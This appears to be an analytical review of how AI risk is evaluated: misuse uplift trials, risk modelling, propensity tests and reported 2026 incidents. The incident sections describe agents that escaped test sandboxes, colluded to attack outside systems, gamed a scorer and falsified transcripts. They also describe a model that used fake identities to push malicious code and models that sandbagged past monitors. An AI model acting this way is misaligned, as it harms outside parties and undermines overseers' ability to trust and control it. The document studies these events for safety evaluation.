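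*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, can't settle the matter because it had only ten novices and used an older OpenAI model, o1. AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in growing cells. Neither finding shows whether using the model more improves results, since keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder at the laboratory tasks.

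### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial seemed to support the view that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for novices, better models may not help them much.

A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), makes this less convincing. It looked at the DNA assembly task, which includes a planning stage that people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked,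 and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate in the laboratory was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, models' mistakes account for a large part of the failure on this task, and models are much easier to improve than people's laboratory skills.

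Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift. Their analysis doesn't show how much more, because a novice may still spoil an experiment even with perfect advice.

Other researchers had already questioned how much protection inexperience offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. One case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but estimating p also requires knowing how many others tried and failed.

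### Trials and tests of newer models

The largest recent trial covers planning rather than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports how Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested one of Amazon's unreleased models with 527 participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the chemical, biological and radiological fields, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject.

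Some participants wrote a fictional attack plan using an ordinary search engine, and others wrote one with the model. A third group began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if the model improved the same rating by at least a tenth of its scale for both new and revised plans, and both improvements were statistically significant.

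Only the radiological plans met this standard for material uplift, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The quality of the model's instructions was a poor predictor of uplift, since experts rated them as at least expert-level in 69% of the chemistry plans and 68% of the radiological ones. A model can give excellent instructions without adding much if people can find good ones elsewhere, or if the plan fails for another reason.

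The standard is strict, and each group in each field had only 35 to 49 participants, so moderate uplift in a field could easily have failed to meet it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have happened. Amazon says that it then trained the model against the radiological risks it had found and updated its filters, and that the model no longer met the standard afterwards.

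These results are more recent than the Active Site trial's, but they cover planning rather than laboratory work. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models. The Active Site trial can't fill that gap because it used the best models available in mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since.

Automation may eventually make novices' manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks related to designing and assembling DNA, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. One task was to write code for a laboratory robot. In a separate check, an OpenAI model wrote code that ran on a real robot and assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person loaded the code and passed error messages back to the model. The three tasks cover only part of any path to harm, and someone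 would still need the robot, the materials and a way to use the result.

### Why cybersecurity is different

A model can often carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas in biology it usually advises a person who then has to do something physical. It can read the target's software, write an attack, run it and see at once whether it worked. With no material to buy and no experiment to wait for, it can repeat failed steps quickly and cheaply. Being able to retry in this way raised the five-step attack's chance of success from 7.8% to 72%.

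Cyber tests can therefore come much closer to real attacks. A benchmark can use flaws from real software, and a simulated company network can run the same programs as a real one. Claude Mythos Preview took over such a simulated network, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, whereas no biology test requires anyone to make a weapon. A cyber test can even lead to a real attack. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, models undergoing an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped from the test environment and broke into another AI company's systems.

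The cost of an attack is also easier to measure. On a set of its cyber tasks, AISI found that an improved scaffold reached the same 25% success rate as an ordinary one with 13% of the tokens. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford nearly eight times as many attempts. Each attempt would be no more likely to succeed, but in the chain from attackers to damage, raising the number of attempts by some factor has the same effect as raising the success rate by that factor.

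Some obstacles remain. A real company may have staff watching for intruders, and a criminal who gets in still has to find something valuable and turn it into money. Those staff may also use AI. According to CSIS, Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If defenders adopt a new model faster than attackers do, the model's marginal risk could be negative, and a test of attack skills alone would not reveal that.

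The comparison means that a cyber result bears more directly on p than a biology result of the same size. It doesn't mean that cyberattacks are the larger risk overall, because most cyberattacks do limited damage, though they are attempted far more often, while a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to calculate the whole chain. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, covers nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

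Murray and colleagues begin with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They take its numbers from past incidents, police and government data, and security companies' reports, and ask a specialist to check them. They divide each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and spreading through it, and assume an attacker must succeed at every stage.

They then connect these numbers to two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimate how an attacker's chances would change with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They first estimate separately, then discuss their disagreements and estimate again. This is called a Delphi study. Finally, a computer draws random values from the ranges the experts gave and multiplies them, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range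 for the total damage.

An invented example shows how small changes can add up. Suppose that a better model increases the number of attackers by a factor of 1.2, attempts per attacker by 1.6, the success rate by 1.5 and the damage per success by 1.25. The expected damage grows by

1.2 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 3.6

No single factor has doubled. The errors in the four estimates also multiply. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. The true increase could then easily be anything from almost nothing to 14-fold.

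Only the benchmark score comes from testing the AI. The baseline rests partly on records, though many attacks go unreported. Estimates of how attackers' behaviour changes with the score are judgements. Nine human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models playing the part of experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

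The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Where both gave estimates, the language models tended to predict less uplift than the humans, and with less uncertainty. If the humans were right, the calculations for the other eight attacks may be too low and may understate the uncertainty.

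Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive an employee, so for that stage the experts had to extrapolate from a model's skill at hacking. The calculation also assumes that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, with no working safeguards.

In the calculation, the best models of 2025 increased expected damage for seven of the nine kinds of attack. No single factor explained the increase, and AI didn't consistently favour either amateurs or skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can see which estimate they disagree with, which is hard when a risk is rated only as "moderate". The method could also show how much a safeguard reduces expected damage, which a capability test can't measure.

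*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, proposes extending the approach to biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It relies on expert judgement because historical data are scarce. Data on biological attacks are much scarcer than data on ransomware, so even the baseline for biology would be largely a guess.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how experts might connect measured uplift to real-world risk. Forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

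One possible explanation for the answer is that only part of the existing risk comes from people whom the AI would help. If that part is a fraction s of the total and becomes five times as large, the total is multiplied by 1 + 4s. A doubling then implies that s is 25%, with the rest coming from sources such as laboratory accidents or attackers who don't need the help. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and there are too few past attacks to check whether 25% is roughly right.

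## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Estimates of misuse start from people who want to cause harm. A loss of control needs no such person, because the AI system itself takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. It has to be able to carry them out, and it also has to attempt them:

chance of harm = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Capability evaluations provide evidence about how likely a model is to succeed at something if it tries, and propensity evaluations provide evidence about how likely it is to try. Suppose two models could each break into a hospital's network in half of their attempts, but the first would try in 1 task out of 100 and the second in 1 out of 100,000. Their capability scores would be the same, but the first model would cause 1,000 times as many break-ins over the same number of tasks.

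The same model can behave very differently when its instructions or surroundings change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases.

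OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger effect. The company measured how often a model broke into surrounding computer systems while working on hacking problems. Adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. A test without them may therefore greatly overstate how often the public product misbehaves. But developers also run models internally without all of these protections, so a good result for the product gives little assurance about internal use.

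### What propensity evaluations measure

A propensity evaluation measures how often a model oversteps when testers give it the opportunity but nobody has told it to.

For one such test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to retrieve a hidden flag. It also planted a second flag as bait (a honeypot) in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. The table compares two OpenAI models on this test and four others. Apollo Research ran the last test listed.

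| Situation | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking problem with a honeypot | Mounting a substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office task blocked by a warning | Looking for a way around the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Action refused by an automatic reviewer | Retrying or bypassing the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Any unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
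| Simulated research task | Falsifying data | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra is the more capable model, so greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to worse behaviour. But each model's rate varies widely from test to test, and no single figure can represent how likely it is to overstep. The evaluators also designed most of these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

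To test the models on more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each continue them from the same point. Another model simulated the computer tools' responses. An automatic monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and flagged 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). At Astra's rate, a million tasks would still produce about 630 flags.

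### When the model recognises the test

A propensity evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This is doubtful if the model can tell it is being tested, and test environments contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

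Evaluators usually search the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for signs that it recognises a test. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed such signs 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo Research's tests, the figure for Astra reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned.

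A simple calculation shows how much recognition can matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't suspect a test. Evaluators will observe a rate of

(1 − *r*) × *m*

If the model recognises half the tests, its real rate is twice the observed rate, which is a manageable error, but if it recognises 98% of them, the real rate is 50 times the observed rate.

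The weak point is *r*, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. When OpenAI left out every coding task where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's advantage therefore isn't explained by the test recognition that the models wrote down, though it might be explained by recognition they didn't. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

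### Good behaviour in one situation and bad behaviour in another

Evaluators could in principle solve the recognition problem by making tests that no model can distinguish from real use, but those tests would still cover only the situations the evaluators thought of.

If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior in that situation is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Apollo Research's 20,000 clean runs therefore put Astra's rate of falsifying data below about 0.015%. But this bound applies only when the instructions explain the harm. Leaving out that explanation is a small change in wording, but the rate without it was 0.17%, about 11 times the bound.

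The honeypot result didn't generalize well to another test either. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models difficult hacking challenges with simulated internet access. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on, and such software was off-limits as a target in this test. Astra attempted complete attacks more often than Sol, whereas in OpenAI's honeypot test Sol had attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none.

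According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's environment was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the 12% rate may overstate how often it would do the same to real people. A model that is better at hacking may also get further in a long attack that a weaker model would abandon. Both are reasons not to conclude that Astra is worse behaved than Sol overall. Even so, a regulator who had seen only one of the two tests would have been confident in a wrong conclusion.

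### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym to test how well several models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Instead, many of the agents found ways to communicate through a shared message board and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An unreleased research model did most of this, although some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

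Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had already worked out the flags by cheating but expected the scorer to check their methods. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

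The incident shows how a capability test can fail to measure what it is meant to. A score is supposed to reflect what one agent can do with the permitted tools, but these agents were pooling their discoveries and using forbidden tools. Evaluators normally catch cheating by reading the transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. The problem extended beyond OpenAI, as AISI reported in the same month that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

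Very hard tests seem to make the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators need hard tasks because models now pass the easy ones, but when a task has no legitimate solution, a persistent agent can earn a reward only by finding an illegitimate one.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It also requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. The company had such monitors before the incident but hadn't applied them to these evaluations. It estimates in hindsight that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It is also training models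 to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July and reported it a week later. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. Seven models made 122 attempts to retrieve protected data from the two networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

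In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, but the comparison is still some evidence that two very capable models can differ in propensity.

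The evaluators' choices contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its intended limits, and AISI hadn't told agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real also matters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. This doesn't show that it knowingly harmed people, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something that played no part in its original reasoning.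 But it does mean evaluators shouldn't dismiss an attack merely because the model wrote that nothing was real.

Test results are even harder to interpret when newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising that they are being tested.

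Other evaluators had accidentally connected models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search found three of the four. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which suggests that such incidents were rare, at least the kind its search could recognise.

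AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

### Many agents at once

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run them in large numbers. Even if agents never influence each other, a rare behaviour becomes likely somewhere in a large group. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of trying something forbidden, the chance that at least one does so is

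1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

When agents can communicate, one agent's discovery becomes available to the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents on the message board at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

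OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took it after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A test of that agent alone might have recorded a refusal. Other agents left the board or objected to what was happening there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, and the 700 came from a group that had already chosen to use a forbidden channel. The proportion of them that joined is therefore not an estimate of how agents in general behave in groups.

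Teams might also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. A good result for a single agent therefore may not hold for a team of its copies.

### Safety through inability

These difficulties with propensity make it attractive to argue from capability alone. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, so there is no need to establish whether it would try. In November 2024, AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

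A safety argument based on capability is sound when the model's ability is low enough. If an attempt to cause harm would succeed at most 0.1% of the time, the chance of harm in any one situation can't exceed 0.1%, however badly the model behaves. It matters much less whether the model recognizes tests or encounters unfamiliar situations, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the model tending to behave well.

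But suppose a later model would succeed half the time. To keep the chance of harm at 0.1%, its developer must show that the model makes an attempt in no more than 0.2% of cases. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 1,500 trials with no attempts. The trials count only if they resemble the situations the model will meet in use and the model doesn't recognise them as tests. As models improve, developers therefore have to support claims about behaviour instead of ability, which is much harder.

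An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability can become false as models improve, even if the test environment stays the same. This has already happened for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level of ability it calls "critical", and that its safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. AISI staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by the institute's own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

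It can also fail when the model's own ability hasn't risen. Tests rarely establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and a bound for one agent may not apply to a group. The agents at OpenAI reached some goals that Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents of similar ability couldn't have reached alone.

A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying. OpenAI found that when it instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. That isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to. But once a model can hide an ability, an argument that it lacks that ability has to include a claim about its propensity, which such arguments were supposed to avoid.

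The argument is still useful for weaker models, and for harms that today's best models are far from being able to cause. The 2026 Singapore Consensus used a broad version of it to judge that AI wasn't yet capable enough for a loss of control. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about that possibility, but its staff regained control, so the incident doesn't refute that judgement.

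Souly and colleagues think that isolation and monitoring are becoming more important where a model can do serious damage, because a developer can't rely on alignment alone. These defences need their own capability tests, in which evaluators instruct the model to escape or to evade the monitors and see whether it can.

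## Warnings drawn from evaluations compared with the harms that followed

By December 2026, capable AI models had been in use long enough to compare some earlier warnings with events. AI-enabled cyberattacks arrived about when one government had forecast. The feared wave of website break-ins and jump in unemployment had not occurred. Several serious harms had causes that capability tests don't cover. Each comparison holds only for the date it was made, because a harm that had not occurred by then may still come.

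### Cyberattacks arrived roughly on schedule

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected only well-resourced attackers to manage the more sophisticated uses of AI, and thought these unlikely before 2025. The centre drew on intelligence and other sources as well as on what models could do, so its forecast is only a partial test of capability evaluations.

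The forecast was fairly accurate. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that sent requests to an AI model and ran the model's commands on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model, a version of Qwen that anyone could download, was well behind the best models of the time. A month later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

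Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the closest match to the warnings. In mid-September, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. The group broke into a few of its targets. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

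The attackers relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Testing only whether models could find new software flaws would have measured a harder skill than this campaign needed. The more relevant skill was carrying out a long series of routine steps, which simulated company networks test better than short puzzles do.

Most of these details come from Anthropic, and security researchers complained that it had published little they could check. The company has an interest in looking vigilant, but also in not advertising that spies use its product.

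### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, turned two of them into working attacks, which became known as PHP2Shell. The maintainers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

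Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build their own attacks before everyone else could install the fixes. This fear was reasonable given tests such as ExploitBench, in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. Some organisations took drastic precautions. Japan's banks went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

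In the first days, attackers made many attempts, but there were almost no confirmed break-ins. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reported that, according to dozens of experts, most of the published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October one network of sensors and decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had also captured 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. There was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

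But such attacks had already happened. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), published on 29 October, described findings from the security company Dream, which had recovered an attacker's own files. A suspected Chinese group had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 5,000, and then to 240 in a few chosen countries. It broke into 24 of these, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of the 24, it only left a way back in. It concentrated on two servers that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

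*Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) calls this campaign AI-enabled. Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese AI services, DeepSeek and Kimi. That shows they had AI tools, but not how much of the work the tools did.

The campaign was serious for its victims but tiny compared with what people had feared. On 30 October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that more than 22.6 million systems were potentially affected, but that nobody had compromised a site running WordPress, the widely used website software. Almost four weeks later, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) put the campaign's total at 25 servers.

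Part of the explanation is that a benchmark usually gives the model one target with one set-up and requires only one success, while a mass attack has to work on millions of servers with different versions, settings and memory limits. Firewalls of one make are much more alike, which is probably why an attack tailored to them worked on several. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr told SC Media UK that the whole industry had been spending its AI budgets on PHP2Shell for barely a week, and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks still weren't happening.

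At least one company was apparently able to build such an attack. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said that his firm had one that worked against standard set-ups, under load and with the usual memory protections switched on. The firm did not release it.

### Professional benchmarks and the job market

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. That December, the company's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that the new model matched or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons, at under 1% of the cost.

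Someone who took that result to measure how replaceable workers were would have expected unemployment to rise sharply. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The rate was then 4.2%. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This doesn't refute Amodei, since his five years run until 2030, but the early end of his range has passed without any sign of the increase.

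The unemployment rate could miss some of the damage. It doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, and hiring had stalled by November. A more direct measure is the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so by this count AI accounts for about 0.3% of the total. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though these jobs do little to help a graphic designer who has been laid off.

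The count of layoffs could be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, which would inflate the count. A company that stops hiring juniors lays nobody off, so the count would barely reflect the early signs of weaker demand for junior workers.

Software should show the effects of AI earlier than most work because models are especially good at writing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against bad code as the explanation. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes doubled,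 and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

A simpler explanation is that coding is only part of producing software. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

An increase of 180% means *s* = 2.8. Overall output would then rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work, with the rest going to tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. The 36% is only an illustration, because 180% is the highest figure in the research and releases may also have become larger. But it shows how a model can greatly improve performance on the task a benchmark measures while only modestly increasing what an employer sells.

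### Harms that capability tests weren't looking for

Deezer, a music streaming service, reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of the plays they received in 2025 were fraudulent.

The fraud works because streaming services pay rights holders according to how often listeners play their songs. In September 2024, US prosecutors alleged that a musician ran 1,040 fake accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that comes to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. A billion plays of one song would attract attention, so he spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of songs, most of which he could get only from AI.

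No test of dangerous capabilities would have flagged a music generator for this. The listeners were programs, so the songs didn't have to be good, just extremely cheap to make.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was much larger. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers took more than $6.3 billion and that US investigators blamed a North Korean group. Binance's own account, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), lists a sham recruitment process, a tampered developer tool and an AI tool belonging to Binance. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that these helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

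Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Tests of cyber-offence measure what a model can do for an attacker who supplies it. Here the attackers used a model that was already inside the company, with whatever permissions its owner had given it. Researchers also test whether outsiders can take over AI agents, but those tests measure a weakness rather than an ability, and the result depends on how each company sets up its tools.

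Harm to chatbot users is harder to establish. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of single questions would miss that kind of failure.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a small failure rate in such conversations would affect many people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these users ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress anyway and some may have found it helpful.

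### Why some harms came sooner than others

Incentives explain much of the difference. A fraudster or a spy profits from a model that works only some of the time, because they can use the successes and ignore the failures. An employer who replaces an accountant with a model has to deal with the failures too. A model that succeeds 70% of the time is therefore useful to a criminal but not yet reliable enough to replace staff.

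Adoption also takes longer when many people have to agree to it. The espionage group needed a few skilled operators and an account. AI can change employment across a country only if thousands of companies reorganise their work and their customers, lawyers and regulators accept the result.

Scale can make up for a lack of ability. The music fraud needed a huge number of cheap songs, and the harm to chatbot users comes from a product that hundreds of millions of people use. In both cases, an analyst would learn more from the number of songs or conversations than from a score on a hard test.

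Defenders had an advantage against PHP2Shell because they knew about it first. Whittaker credits early repairs at large web hosts, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and some luck. But Amazon had seen attempted attacks from 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, so at least some attackers either learned of the flaws early or found them independently.

Physical limits also constrain biological weapons, as the laboratory trials with novices showed. Serious attacks are so rare that a period without one is only weak evidence that AI has not increased the danger. Suppose they happened once every 20 years on average before AI, and AI doubled the rate to once every 10. The chance of seeing none in a year and a half would fall only from 93% to 86%.

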